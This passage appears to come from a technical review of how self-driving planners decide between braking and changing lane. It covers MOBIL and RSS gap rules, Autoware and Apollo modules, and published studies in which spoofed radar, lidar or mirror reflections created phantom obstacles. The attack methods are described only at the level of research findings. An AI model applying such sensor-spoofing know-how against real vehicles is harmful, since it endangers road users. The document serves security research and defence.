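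(ã_c − a_c) + p [(ãₙ − aₙ) + (ãₒ − aₒ)] > Δa_th

The letter c stands for the car itself, n for the new follower and o for the old one, and a tilde marks the acceleration after the change. The politeness factor p weights the other drivers' gains and losses. The total must exceed a threshold, Δa_th.

In the stalled-car example, a self-driving car is travelling at 15 metres per second, 60 metres behind the stalled car. If it stays in its lane, the driver model makes it brake at 3.3 m/s² straight away. It would not need to brake in the clear left lane, so changing lane gains it 3.3 m/s². A driver 40 metres back in that lane, travelling at 20 metres per second, would have to brake at slightly more than 3.3 m/s², which the safety rule allows. With a threshold of 0.2 and nobody behind in the right lane, a driver with p = 0.2 changes lane, while one with p = 1, who counts the follower's loss in full,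 stays and brakes. If the follower were only 30 metres back, it would have to brake at 6 m/s², and the safety rule would forbid the change whatever the value of p.

In this model the follower reacts instantly. Kesting and colleagues put human reaction time at about one second, during which a follower at 20 metres per second covers half of the 40-metre gap. A planner that used the rule unchanged would therefore rely on the driver behind reacting unrealistically fast. MOBIL also leaves out the earlier stages of a lane change, such as adjusting speed to reach a gap.

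### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A second approach includes the reaction time in its definition of a safe distance. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They wanted rules based on what a careful driver may reasonably expect of others, and they wanted developers to be able to prove that a car follows those rules.

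For two cars travelling in the same direction, RSS assumes a bad case. The front car brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect. The rear car accelerates throughout its reaction time and only then brakes, at a modest rate. The distance is safe if the cars still don't collide:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_accel)² / (2 a_min) − v_f² / (2 a_max)

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the reaction time. The rear car accelerates at up to a_accel and then brakes at no less than a_min, while the front car brakes at no more than a_max. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave these values for discussion with regulators.

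Suppose the reaction time is half a second and the three rates are 2, 4 and 8 m/s². A car travelling at 15 metres per second must then keep 26 metres behind another car at the same speed, but 40 metres behind a stalled one, because a stationary car has no braking distance to add to the gap. If a_max were infinite, the car would have to keep as far from every vehicle ahead as from a stationary one, which would make normal traffic impossible.

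RSS also defines a safe sideways distance. Under RSS, a situation is dangerous only when both this distance and the distance along the road are too short. When the car approaches a stalled vehicle in its own lane, the sideways distance is already too short, so the car must brake once the distance ahead falls below the limit. When a vehicle is alongside in the next lane, the distance along the road is already too short, so if the sideways distance also falls below its limit, each vehicle must stop moving towards the other. RSS allows a swerve to avoid a crash caused by someone else's mistake only if the swerve respects these limits for every other road user.

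Like MOBIL, RSS lets a lane change slow the follower down. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a car would block traffic if it waited for a gap that required nobody else to adjust. The required gap depends heavily on the settings. Autoware's *Lane Change design* describes an RSS check that, by default, assumes a two-second reaction time for the following driver and braking of only 1 m/s² by both vehicles. With those values and no acceleration during the reaction time, the formula requires 128 metres between a car at 15 metres per second and a follower at 20, compared with the 37 metres MOBIL required. Autoware's check also adds a time margin, which this calculation leaves out.

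### Braking distance and steering distance

When an obstacle appears late, the car may not have room for every manoeuvre. A car that brakes at a steady rate a from speed v stops in a distance of v²/(2a). To move sideways by a width w, it can accelerate towards the new lane at the same rate a for half the time, then slow its sideways movement at that rate for the other half. This takes 2√(w/a) seconds, during which the car continues forward at speed v.

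Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, while steering distance grows only in proportion to it. With a lane width of 3.5 metres and an acceleration of 3 m/s² for both manoeuvres, the sideways move takes 2.2 seconds at any speed.

| Speed | Distance to stop | Distance to move over one lane |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 17 m | 22 m |
| 13 m/s (47 km/h) | 28 m | 28 m |
| 25 m/s (90 km/h) | 104 m | 54 m |

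In town, a car can usually stop in less distance than it needs to change lane. On a fast road, it could steer round a real stalled car first detected 80 metres away, but it could not stop in time. A sideways nudge of 0.8 metres needs less room than a full lane change. It takes about one second, so above roughly 6 metres per second it also needs less distance than stopping.

This simple model leaves out reaction time, and every half-second of delay adds 12.5 metres to both distances at 25 metres per second. It treats the car as a point that can slide sideways, but a real car has to turn, and it takes up more width when turned. The model also ignores the limited grip of the tyres, which is lower in the wet and is shared between braking and steering. It assumes that the next lane is empty. It also leaves out the effect of each manoeuvre on speed. After steering, the car is still travelling at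 full speed, whereas braking reduces the force of a collision even when it starts too late to prevent one.

In *Safe Swerve Maneuvers for Autonomous Driving*, De Iaco, Smith and Czarnecki tested whether steering still has an advantage in a more realistic calculation. They added swerves to RSS, using a model of a car that has to turn to move sideways, and included its reaction time and the extra width it takes up at an angle. They then compared the results with a more detailed model that included tyre grip. They found that a car that can swerve can safely follow the one in front more closely than RSS allows for braking. Their calculation assumes that there is a free lane or shoulder to one side and that the car either brakes or swerves but never does both at once.

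Routine lane changes are far gentler than the one in the table. Autoware's default lateral acceleration for a lane change is at most 0.65 m/s², and its default lateral jerk is 0.5 m/s³. At that jerk, according to a formula in its avoidance documentation, a 3.5-metre shift takes about six seconds, during which a car moving at 10 m/s travels 61 metres. The car also spends two to four seconds preparing, with its indicator on. A planner limited to manoeuvres like this will often have to brake where an emergency swerve would have worked.

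### Stopping, passing and changing lane in Autoware

Autoware's *Behavior Path Planner* lists separate modules for steering around stationary obstacles, for avoiding them by changing lane, and for lane changes in general.

If the stalled car is in the middle of the lane, the first of these modules does not steer around it by default, and the self-driving car stops behind it. According to Autoware, the software cannot yet distinguish a broken-down car from one waiting in traffic, so the module goes around only vehicles that have stopped away from the lane's centre. Operators can allow the module to handle doubtful cases like this, but they may then have to approve the manoeuvre. The module never steers around a vehicle in a lane that has other lanes on both sides, because its design assumes that nobody parks there.

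If the stalled car has pulled over, the module plans a path around it. By default, this path may use a neighbouring lane, even one for oncoming traffic. The module checks the lane the self-driving car would enter, and if that lane is busy, the self-driving car stops short of the obstacle and waits.

The second module comes closest to a passive lane change. According to a copy of its documentation, *behavior path avoidance by lane change module*, it takes over when the number of obstacles to avoid in the car's lane exceeds a set value and a neighbouring lane is available. With fewer obstacles, the car shifts sideways as usual. The second module uses the same filter as the first module, so a car that has broken down in the middle of the lane probably doesn't trigger it by default either.

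The general lane-change module starts only when the car is not in the preferred lane for its route. It generates several candidate paths with different accelerations and checks them against the surrounding traffic. If none is safe, the car keeps to its earlier path and, if possible, stops where it still has room to change lane later. Once the car has been stationary for three seconds, the software classifies it as stuck and relaxes the safety check if there is an obstacle in front.

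A human operator can also overrule the software and order a lane change. Autoware gives the example of a car that needs two lane changes before a left turn but stops because an obstacle prevents the second. An older page, Autoware's *behavior path planner lane change*, warns that a forced change ignores all safety checks. Autoware now has a separate module, the *Rear Collision Checker*, which examines the finished trajectory for possible collisions with vehicles approaching from behind or from the side.

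### Why planners penalise a change of plan

A planner that plans from scratch several times a second can easily switch back and forth between plans. Suppose stopping behind the stalled car carries 50 penalty points and changing lane carries 49. If small errors in the measured positions shift each total by a point or two, the plan with the lower total may be different in every cycle. The car would begin to move left, turn back and begin again, and drivers behind it couldn't tell what it was going to do.

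A penalty for switching prevents this. If the penalty is five points, the car switches only to a plan that scores more than five points better. The threshold in MOBIL's second rule has a similar effect, and so does OpenPlanner's penalty for moving between rollouts. Autoware's lane-change module counts how often its checks find a lane change in progress unsafe, and can cancel the manoeuvre only after the count passes a limit.

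All of these measures also make the car slower to abandon a bad plan. Autoware's avoidance module treats an obstacle as still present for a while after the detector loses it, which the documentation says increases false positives. One setting, on by default, cancels the manoeuvre if every obstacle has gone and the car has not yet begun to move over. But the same page also says that the avoidance path remains even when the obstacle disappears, so the documentation may be partly out of date.

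Changing the plan becomes harder once the car is moving sideways. During the preparation phase of a lane change, Autoware can cancel and stay in its lane. Later, it has to plan a separate path back, because suddenly returning to the original path would mean abrupt steering. The developers have done only limited road testing of this return path, and they describe its limit on sideways jerk as arbitrary. If the car cannot return safely, it completes the lane change. If another vehicle approaches during an avoidance manoeuvre, the avoidance module neither reverses the shift nor adds a stop. According to its documentation, an operator must take over until someone writes a module for this case.

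## Can a false obstacle force an unsafe lane change?

A lane change is hard to undo, even when the obstacle was real. If the obstacle was false, the car has taken the risk of changing lanes needlessly. Security researchers argue that someone could cause this deliberately, and it could also happen by accident.

A manoeuvre is forced if the car would not have made it without the false obstacle. Applying this definition means comparing two drives with the same car, road and traffic, where the only difference is whether the false obstacle is on the planner's list. A lane change that happens on both drives because the route requires it is not forced. If the car changes lane only when the false obstacle is on the list, the change is forced, even if the car moves smoothly and leaves everyone plenty of room.

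A forced lane change can therefore be harmless. It is unsafe if it leaves another road user too little room to respond, for instance if a driver behind has to brake harder than MOBIL's limit of about 4 m/s². For a phantom to cause a lane change like that, all of the following have to be true:

- The false object survives sensor fusion.
- It lasts long enough for the tracker to confirm it and the planner to act on it.
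- The planner does not discount it.
- Changing lane scores better than braking.
- The lane change is itself dangerous.
- No later check or person intervenes.

Even if each of these six conditions held 80% of the time when the earlier ones did, all six would hold only about a quarter of the time.

### The Buffalo radar test

The main evidence comes from *Who Is in Control?* (Sun, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2021), a study led from the University at Buffalo. The team made a test car's radar detect obstacles that were not there and looked at how the Apollo driving software responded. A 2020 preprint of the study describes the lane-change test.

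The researchers drove a Lincoln MKZ at about 10 miles per hour in a car park and fed the radar's detections to Apollo. The test was software-in-the-loop, so Apollo planned a response but did not steer or brake the car. When a false obstacle appeared in the lane, Apollo first chose to slow down and decided to change lane only once the obstacle was near. In other scenarios with false obstacles, it planned to brake hard or stay still. The researchers also proposed two ways of detecting false radar signals.

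This is stronger evidence than a simulation in which someone adds an object to a list, because the phantom came from a physical radar on a moving car and lasted long enough to affect more than one decision. A well-known planner then chose a lane change that nothing on the road justified.

The test did not include public traffic, so it cannot show how Apollo's gap check would have handled nearby vehicles. The obstacles came from radar alone, with no camera or lidar data to check them against. The researchers also drove the car themselves, so it never acted on Apollo's decisions. Under Apollo's control, the car would have slowed when Apollo first planned to slow, and it might have stopped well short of the phantom obstacle. Because the researchers set the speed instead, the phantom could come nearer than Apollo had planned. The lane change may therefore be partly a product of the test method.

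The speed is also unclear, because the preprint gives 30 miles per hour for the lane-change scenario. A car that brakes or steers at 3 m/s² can stop from 10 miles per hour in 3.3 metres but needs 9.7 metres to move over one lane. At 30 miles per hour, either manoeuvre takes about 30 metres. A lack of room to brake therefore can't explain a late lane change at the lower speed. The planner may have scored a lane change above waiting behind an obstacle.

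### Checking the explanation against the formula

*Who is in Control?* explains the decision with the EM planner's cost formula, in which the obstacle penalty rises as the distance shrinks. If "distance" means the length of road between the car and the obstacle, the formula seems to fit the result well. A distant false obstacle would add a small penalty, so the car would only slow, while a near one would add enough to make the car leave its lane.

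Fan and colleagues' original path formula, however, uses the gap a candidate path would leave beside the obstacle, no matter how far ahead the obstacle is. Only the smoothness term depends on how much road is left, and it penalises late lane changes more than early ones. The path formula on its own would therefore favour changing lane early.

The speed formula offers a better explanation. Suppose a car is travelling at its target speed of 15 metres per second, plans eight seconds ahead and would brake at 2 m/s² to stop five metres short of an obstacle. If all the weights are one and the formula squares the lost speed, as in the earlier example, the cost of staying in the lane grows as the car approaches:

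| Distance to the obstacle | Braking within the next eight seconds | Cost of lost speed |
|---|---|---|
| 181 m | None | 0 |
| 121 m | The last four seconds | About 85 |
| 61 m | Starts at once | About 700 |

The speed formula has its own obstacle penalty, based on the car's distance from each obstacle. Both effects could make a planner stay in its lane at first and leave it later. They don't explain why Apollo slowed before it changed lane. The choice between lanes also depends on safety rules that Fan and colleagues do not specify. The published formulas are compatible with the Buffalo result but do not predict it.

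### How far a sensor error travels

Zhang and colleagues warn against assuming that an attack is dangerous on the road because it succeeds against one component. They represent each published attack as a chain of errors that runs from the sensor through detection, tracking, prediction and planning to a physical effect, with conditions for each error to lead to the next.

| Condition for the error to reach the road | Why it may fail |
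|---|---|
| The error dominates sensor fusion | Another sensor contradicts it |
| It is precise enough | Weather, lighting, sensor noise and gaps in the attacker's knowledge make the result uncertain |
| It continues from frame to frame | Filters and trackers correct brief faults |
| It appears close to the car's path | Distant objects call for no urgent response, and nearby ones are harder to fake |
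| The driving situation makes it matter | Indirect errors, such as a misread sign or a wrong prediction, cause harm only in particular scenes |

The last condition is the easiest for a phantom in the lane to meet. Zhang and colleagues accept that a false object directly ahead obviously affects planning, and they give stopping as the effect. Their main table lists stalling, braking and lane changes as possible results of false radar objects, if the car relies on radar alone. Of the 34 kinds of attack in the table, one other has a lane change listed as a result. For false objects in camera and lidar data, the table lists braking.

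The survey is limited because the researchers built its chains by hand from published papers and offer them as a qualitative guide. They asked 15 specialists in vehicle security to review chains for papers the specialists had written or knew well. At least 90 per cent rated the chains correct or largely correct on each measure of correctness, but only 53 per cent approved of how the chains represent uncertainty. The survey is more useful for finding missing evidence than for estimating how often an attack would work.

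#### Fusion

Much of the missing evidence concerns sensor fusion. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers had evaluated only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation with fusion in place. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies and also found that most concerned single sensors, though its simulation suggests that deception can defeat fusion too.

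How well fusion protects against phantoms depends on its rules. If the software accepts an object only when two sensors agree, it rejects a phantom that appears only in the radar data. Autoware's tracker is closer to accepting objects from a single sensor, since its settings let some individual detection streams start a track. The Buffalo result could therefore apply to a car with several sensors, but only if its fusion rules let radar introduce an obstacle by itself.

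#### Persistence

Phantom obstacles can last a long time even without an attacker. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) describe a false detection in a public driving dataset that a tracker kept for 19 seconds. It was 20 to 25 metres ahead of a car moving at about 8 metres per second. They calculated that the car would have had to brake at between 0.2 and 1.6 m/s² at each moment to respond to it, which would have added up to 7.2 metres per second of lost speed over the whole episode. They did not use a planner, so these figures describe the braking that the phantom seemed to require, not how a car responded.

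A long-lasting phantom does not necessarily cause a lane change. If the car in this example kept its speed, the phantom must have moved along in front of it, as a real car would. Many planners would have followed it. Autoware's module for avoiding static objects would have ignored it, because the module steers only around stopped objects.

The example is also unusually severe. Kaul and colleagues examined errors across two datasets, including missed objects as well as false ones, and 65 to 93 per cent fell below the thresholds they had chosen for a critical error.

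A phantom obstacle can trigger braking much sooner than a lane change. Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, found that simulated phantoms triggered emergency braking in 41.8 per cent of highway runs, mostly after lasting less than 0.3 seconds, but the controllers they tested could not change lane. Autoware's default settings include two to four seconds of preparation before a routine lane change, during which the software can still cancel, so the car should usually stay in its lane if the phantom vanishes quickly.

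#### Discounting a doubtful object

The published cost formulas contain no term for the probability that an obstacle exists, which supports the premise that planners treat a phantom like any other obstacle. Other parts of the software can still weaken an error without calculating that probability. Zhang and colleagues give examples from Apollo, which smooths an object's past movement before predicting its path, may skip the prediction if the object is hardly moving, and switches between prediction methods according to the situation. They argue that a test system made by connecting a detector, a tracker and a predictor can leave out these details and misrepresent an attack's effect.

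These details offer little protection against a stationary phantom in the lane, because the planner can determine without prediction that a stationary object will still be in the way. Prediction can even make some errors worse by extending the path of a more distant phantom until it appears to conflict with the car's own path.

### Why one planner stops and another changes lane

Published tests of false obstacles more often end in braking than in a lane change like the Buffalo planner's. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used mirrors to deceive lidar, and the software commanded a stop in every successful trial. Tests with real obstructions suggest that the response depends heavily on the planner.

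*CommonRoad-Game* (2026) presents a simulator in which a person can drive among automated cars. The researchers recorded a human driver suddenly changing lane and stopping in front of an automated car, blocking its way, and then replayed the recording against different planners. One planner used the Intelligent Driver Model, which controls only speed. Another generated many candidate paths and assumed that the human driver would keep the same speed and heading. The car using this planner changed lane, which brought it closer to the human driver's car.

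Roadworks produced a wider range of responses in *Dash2Sim* (2026), which turns dashcam videos into driving simulations. At a Charlotte site, a car had to enter the opposing lane to pass a boom lift. The rule-based planner PDM-Closed, which cannot change lanes, stalled behind the cones. Two machine-learning planners, Diffusion Planner and Pluto, left the lane. At a Chicago site, PDM-Closed barely moved, Pluto followed the human driver's route between the queue and the roadworks, and Diffusion Planner steered into the coned-off area towards a parked truck.

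All of these obstructions were real, so the planners were right to respond to them. A planner that treats a phantom obstacle as real has the same options as it would with a real one, so the comparison is still relevant to phantoms. PDM-Closed would probably stop, while a planner that can leave its lane might make a sensible detour or a bad one.

The effort each manoeuvre requires also does not determine whether a car will brake or steer. Kaul and colleagues score braking and steering separately. For a stationary, car-sized object 25 metres directly ahead of a car travelling at 8 metres per second, their formulas give 1.4 m/s² of braking or about 2.3 m/s² of sideways acceleration. The lower braking figure does not necessarily mean braking is easier, because the steering figure uses a cautious estimate of how soon the two could collide, which allows for either of them to change speed. The calculation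 also leaves out lanes, road edges and vehicles alongside, which a planner must consider before choosing to steer.

### When an unneeded lane change becomes unsafe

A false obstacle in the car's lane should not make the car cut anyone off if the planner's other data is correct, including the positions and speeds of vehicles in the next lane. Before changing lanes to avoid the obstacle, the planner checks for a gap, just as it would if the obstacle were real. If another car is alongside, this check should rule out the lane change, and the self-driving car should brake unnecessarily instead. If there is room, the car makes an unnecessary lane change.

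For a false obstacle to force a dangerous lane change, something else usually has to go wrong as well.

A phantom obstacle could lead to an unsafe lane change if the gap check misses a real vehicle, such as a motorcycle hidden behind a lorry. The phantom creates another occasion on which this mistake can lead to a crash, though it does not cause the mistake itself. The extra risk depends on how many lane changes phantoms cause and how often the gap check wrongly allows one, neither of which the Buffalo test measured.

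A single fault could also distort how the car perceives both its own lane and the one beside it. When Roberts and colleagues altered a simulated car's estimate of its own position, everything around it shifted relative to the car. Radar deception might also misplace real vehicles, and Sun and colleagues study this kind of attack too. The gap check then offers much less protection, because it relies on accurate positions for nearby vehicles. The Buffalo team reports that its multi-step scenarios can end in a fatal crash, but these combine several deceptions, so they do not isolate the effect of one phantom obstacle.

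#### How much room counts as enough

A gap check can also work as designed and still allow a lane change that makes another driver brake hard. In the earlier example with a stalled car, MOBIL allowed the car to change lanes even though the driver behind had to brake at 3.3 m/s², while the RSS formula with Autoware's default settings would have forbidden it. Such braking may be acceptable if the lane really is blocked, but it is unnecessary if the obstacle is a phantom. Whether a forced lane change counts as safe therefore depends partly on how developers set the check.

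The order of events in the Buffalo test also matters here, because a car that slows before changing lane needs a longer gap. The figures below apply MOBIL's safety rule and assume the same normal driver as before is approaching from behind at 20 metres per second.

| Speed of the car changing lane | Smallest gap allowed |
|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 36.6 m |
| 10 m/s | 54.3 m |
| 5 m/s | 72.0 m |

A check that uses the car's current speed will refuse more lane changes as the car slows. In steady traffic, the car will probably stop in its lane with nothing in front of it. A driver behind may then run into it, which is a different danger from an unsafe lane change. If the check used the car's speed from a few seconds earlier, it could approve a gap that had become far too short.

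#### Evidence from a road junction

The closest experiment on phantom obstacles and traffic gaps involved crossing a road rather than changing lane. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) simulated a car at a junction without traffic lights, where five vehicles on a one-way street had right of way. The control software predicted gaps in this traffic, chose the nearest one it could reach within the speed limit, and adjusted the car's speed to arrive in time. There were 8,695 simulations with normal sensor errors and 9,661 with a further fault added to the information sent to the control software.

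Phantom vehicles raised the odds of a collision to 2.23 times the baseline, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.53 to 3.17. Collisions remained uncommon because the baseline odds were about one in a hundred. Hiding a real vehicle raised the odds more, to 5.2 times the baseline.

Hidden vehicles had the larger effect, which fits the argument that gap checks fail mainly when they miss real traffic. The result for phantoms is harder to reconcile with that argument. A phantom vehicle should rule out a gap, but it may also make the car aim for a different gap or arrive at a different time, and the new plan can be worse. A phantom might affect a lane change in the same way if the planner adjusts the car's speed to reach a particular gap.

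This comparison has limits. The control software was deliberately simple and could not steer around anything. The researchers also added the phantoms after the perception stage, so a tracker could not have removed them. In some runs, a phantom could appear or disappear from one processing cycle to the next, and cycles averaged only 14.5 milliseconds. A planner that receives only confirmed tracks would receive fewer such changes.

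Some planners may not separately check for a gap in the next lane. If a neural network produces the whole path, its ability to avoid traffic in that lane comes from training, and may be weaker in situations that the training data rarely covered. In *Dash2Sim*, Diffusion Planner, a learned planner, turned towards the parked truck as it manoeuvred to pass an obstruction. With planners like this, it is harder to argue that an unneeded lane change will at least be safe.

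### Checks and people after the decision

Software can still stop a lane change after the planner has chosen it. Fan and colleagues describe an emergency module in Apollo that takes over when earlier modules can no longer function normally. A false obstacle might not trigger it, because every module may be working as designed on false information. Autoware's check for vehicles approaching from behind is more relevant because it could stop a car from moving into a gap that is too short, but it would not block an unneeded lane change into an empty lane.

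A supervising driver who can see that the road ahead is clear has information the planner lacks, and can tell that something is wrong when the car starts indicating. Autoware's two to four seconds of preparation are longer than the human reaction time of about one second given by Kesting and colleagues. That may be enough for someone who is watching the road, but Nascimento and colleagues note that human intervention often comes late and that people become less vigilant when they supervise automation. An emergency swerve leaves less time, since crossing a lane at a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s² takes about 2.2 seconds in total.

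A car without a human driver depends on its own software, or on a remote operator who notices in time, to prevent an unsafe lane change. The Buffalo test could not show whether any of these safeguards would work, because Apollo's decision to change lane never reached the steering.

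## Experiments in which the car braked or would not move

Stopping is the more common result in published tests, but it is less safe than it looks. A car that stops for nothing in a live lane can cause a crash, because drivers behind it have no reason to expect it to stop.

Unlike the Buffalo team, researchers in at least two studies let the driving software control a real car while its lidar detected something that wasn't there. Both tests took place at low speed and ended with the car stopped.

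### The mirror study on the road and in simulation

*Seeing is Deceiving* reports a road experiment and a simulation. The sensor fooled in both was the lidar. Mirrors mislead lidar in the same way that shop windows do.

| | On the road | In simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | A Kia Soul electric car | A virtual car in the CARLA simulator |
| Driving software | Autoware.AI, an older version of Autoware | CARLA's built-in driving agent |
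| Source of the phantom | Real reflections | Points calculated from earlier mirror measurements |
| Speed | 8 km/h | Just over 25 km/h |
| Result | The car stopped | The car stopped in about a second and a following car hit it |

On the road, Autoware followed a route with a turn near the mirrors while a safety driver was ready to intervene. In every successful trial, the planner stopped the car for a phantom obstacle. The phantom appeared at different times in different set-ups. In one, it appeared only when the car was within a few metres, and the car halted abruptly. In others, the car stopped partway into the turn or well before it. The researchers had listed a swerve into the next lane as a possible result, but they report only stops.

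The detector sometimes labelled the phantom a car, with up to 74 per cent confidence, and sometimes labelled it "unknown", with a low score. Later modules also treated the unknown object as an obstacle, and in one road trial the car made a full stop for it. Taş and Stiller criticised this behaviour, writing that planners treat all objects alike.

The road trials show what Autoware decided but give little indication of how dangerous the decision would be in traffic. At 8 km/h, a car braking at 3 m/s² stops in less than a metre. The crash happened in simulation, where the car braked at roughly 7 m/s², which is hard but possible on a dry road. The researchers simulated three versions with different phantoms, and the following car hit the stopped car each time.

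The simulation differed from the road test in driving software as well as speed. The crash also depends on how the researchers programmed the following car, which used a basic rule for keeping its distance and reacted too late. With the RSS values used earlier, a follower at 25 km/h needs a gap of about 8.6 metres if it reacts in half a second, and about 15 metres if it takes a full second. The normal driver in Kesting and colleagues' model aims for only about 12 metres at this speed, so a collision with a human driver is plausible. But we can't estimate how often that would happen from three crashes with the same simulated follower.

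The road tests also covered only clear, dry weather and one family of lidars.

### The first result, from 2019

The idea that a false lidar object could stop a car appeared earlier, in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019). The team tested Apollo 3.0 with recordings from local roads in Sunnyvale, California. They first tried false returns like those earlier researchers had produced, including a false wall, but Apollo's neural network did not identify any of them as an obstacle. They then searched for false data that it would identify as one, assuming full access to the network's workings, and succeeded about 75 per cent of the time.

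The researchers fed the altered recordings to Apollo's simulator to see how the planner would respond. In one scene, the planner cut the car's speed from 43 km/h to zero within a second. In another, the car was waiting at a red light and did not move after it turned green.

The simulator doesn't model the physics of a car, so the simulated vehicle follows the planner's commands exactly, even when a real one couldn't. Stopping from 43 km/h in one second takes braking of about 12 m/s², which is more than ordinary road tyres can normally deliver. At 8 m/s², the car would need 1.5 seconds and nearly nine metres to stop. The researchers aimed to create obstacles about five metres ahead, so a real car would probably have driven through the phantom's position before it stopped. They acknowledge that their results don't show how the attack would perform on the road.

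Cao and colleagues also explain why Apollo stopped instead of going round the phantom. The software could overtake moving vehicles and pass stationary ones only from a minimum distance, by default 15 metres for a stationary obstacle, and the phantom was already closer than that. In the Buffalo test, however, Apollo selected a lane change only when the false obstacle was near. The two results are compatible if "near" still meant more than 15 metres, or if the rules had changed between versions.

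### What later tests found about newer lidars

For several years, researchers tested false lidar objects mainly on one first-generation sensor. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) compared nine lidars and could produce a false object of a chosen shape only on that model. Takami Sato says in Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks* that this works only on first-generation systems. Many newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or give them a pattern that the sensor can recognise. Manufacturers introduced these features to keep lidars from interfering with one another, but the features also make the sensors harder to deceive.

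Newer lidars are still vulnerable, and the same comparison found that their protective features may work less well than researchers had expected. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024) reports that existing attacks succeed more than 35 per cent of the time against industry-grade detectors, even when the lidar randomises its timing. Both findings can be true, because a detector may report an object even if the attacker can't control its exact shape. These results for detectors don't show how a whole car would respond.

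Newer lidars also remain exposed to the opposite error. The researchers were able to hide five real cars from them, according to Newswise.

*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (October 2026) describes a lidar chip meant to close more of these gaps. The sensor uses random settings for each pulse and is designed to use only the echoes of its own laser. The paper's main example of harm is a pedestrian who disappears from the data, but if the design works, it should also reject false objects made with someone else's light.

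Checking that the returning light came from the lidar itself would not reject a phantom made by a mirror, because the mirror reflects the lidar's own light. The researchers who tested mirrors tried a thermal camera instead, which showed that the place where the lidar reported a vehicle was the same temperature as the ground around it. This works less well in hot weather, when real objects may also be close to the road's temperature.

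One proposed safeguard is to compare the lidar with an ordinary camera and slow down while the two disagree. Ignoring every object that only the lidar detects would be a mistake, because cameras can miss real obstacles in the dark. A phantom obstacle created by a mirror produces much the same disagreement as a real obstacle that the camera has missed, so the car may brake as a precaution.

### What later tests found about speed

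In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested a small development vehicle controlled by Autoware.AI and fitted with a first-generation lidar. They made the lidar detect a false wall across the road. The vehicle, travelling at up to 15 km/h, the fastest the private test road allowed, stopped in front of the false wall and stayed there until the attack ended.

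Cao and colleagues had failed to make Apollo's neural network detect a false wall. The later test used a simpler detector, which grouped neighbouring lidar points into clusters and could count a cluster as an obstacle even if it didn't look like any particular kind of object. This difference may explain why the later wall stopped a vehicle when the earlier one had failed, although the researchers had also improved their equipment in the meantime.

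The team ran a separate test with a car at 60 km/h, with no driving software in control. The lidar recorded the false wall when the car was about 20 metres away, which the researchers give as the braking distance at that speed without reaction time. They conclude that hard braking would be inevitable. Stopping before the wall would indeed require hard braking, at almost 7 m/s². But the test measured only the sensor data, so it can't show whether a planner would have received the wall as an obstacle, or whether it would have braked or tried to steer. The researchers say that randomised pulse timing in newer lidars can effectively block this kind of false object.

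The low speeds may be one reason why most of the published results are stops, since a slow car can stop in less distance than it needs to change lane. A wall across the road also leaves no obvious way round. Lane changes could be more common on a fast road with an open lane beside the car, but neither of these teams let software drive a real car in those conditions.

### When real objects stop the car

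A planner can also stop the car needlessly when the sensor data are correct. Wan and colleagues looked for this fault in three planners from Apollo and Autoware using PlanFuzz, a program that creates driving scenes and searches for ones in which a planner is too cautious.

A test program can easily recognise a collision, but an unnecessary stop is harder to recognise because stopping is often right. The researchers therefore wrote conditions based on ordinary driving norms. For example, a car following a lane should keep going if all the stationary objects are completely outside that lane and no other road user is moving towards it. PlanFuzz adds objects to a scene, adjusts any that break the conditions, and runs the planner. If the planner still gives up the manoeuvre, PlanFuzz has found a flaw. It also measures how close each calculation came to the wrong decision, and builds new scenes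 from the closest ones.

PlanFuzz started with 11,912 scenes in eight kinds of driving situation and found nine previously unknown flaws, at least one in each planner. Eight could keep the car from reaching its destination, seven of them by stopping it permanently. The ninth could cause an emergency stop. The program was searching for unusual failures, so these numbers don't measure how often the planners would stop needlessly in everyday traffic.

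In follow-up tests with simulations and recorded sensor data, Apollo or Autoware stopped permanently on an empty road or in front of an empty junction because of objects beside the road. In another case, the software gave up a necessary lane change because of a vehicle behind that was not going to change lanes. None of these cases involved a phantom obstacle.

#### How a safety margin can block an empty lane

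One of the nine flaws is in the Apollo 5.0 rule described earlier, which adds a 0.4-metre margin around obstacles. Wan and colleagues take 2.7 metres as the minimum width of an urban lane. If objects sit just outside the lane on both sides, the two margins can reduce its calculated usable width to 1.9 metres. Apollo's default car is 2.11 metres wide, so the software treats the lane as blocked even though nothing is in it.

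A car in the middle of that lane would have nearly 30 centimetres to spare on each side. A human driver would probably slow down and go through. On a road with only one lane, Apollo would wait for as long as the objects stayed there. The researchers found the same flaw in version 6.0, then the latest, and found that Autoware used similar logic with an even larger margin.

The car stops because a fixed margin makes the software treat a slightly tight gap as impassable. Better detection wouldn't prevent this, even if it raised the existence probability to 100 per cent, because the objects are real and the software already locates them correctly.

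One remedy would be to shrink the margin as the car slows, so that the car could pass at walking pace. Another would be to use a penalty that rises as the gap narrows, as in the EM planner, and reject a path only at a much smaller distance. Both would leave less room for error if the detector misplaced an object slightly, so a designer can't simply remove the margin.

#### Why a permanent stop is a safety problem

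Wan and colleagues classify most of these flaws as failures to complete the journey, but point out that such failures can also put people at risk. An emergency stop on a motorway exit ramp could cause a rear-end crash, and a car that blocks its lane may force others to pass on the wrong side of the road.

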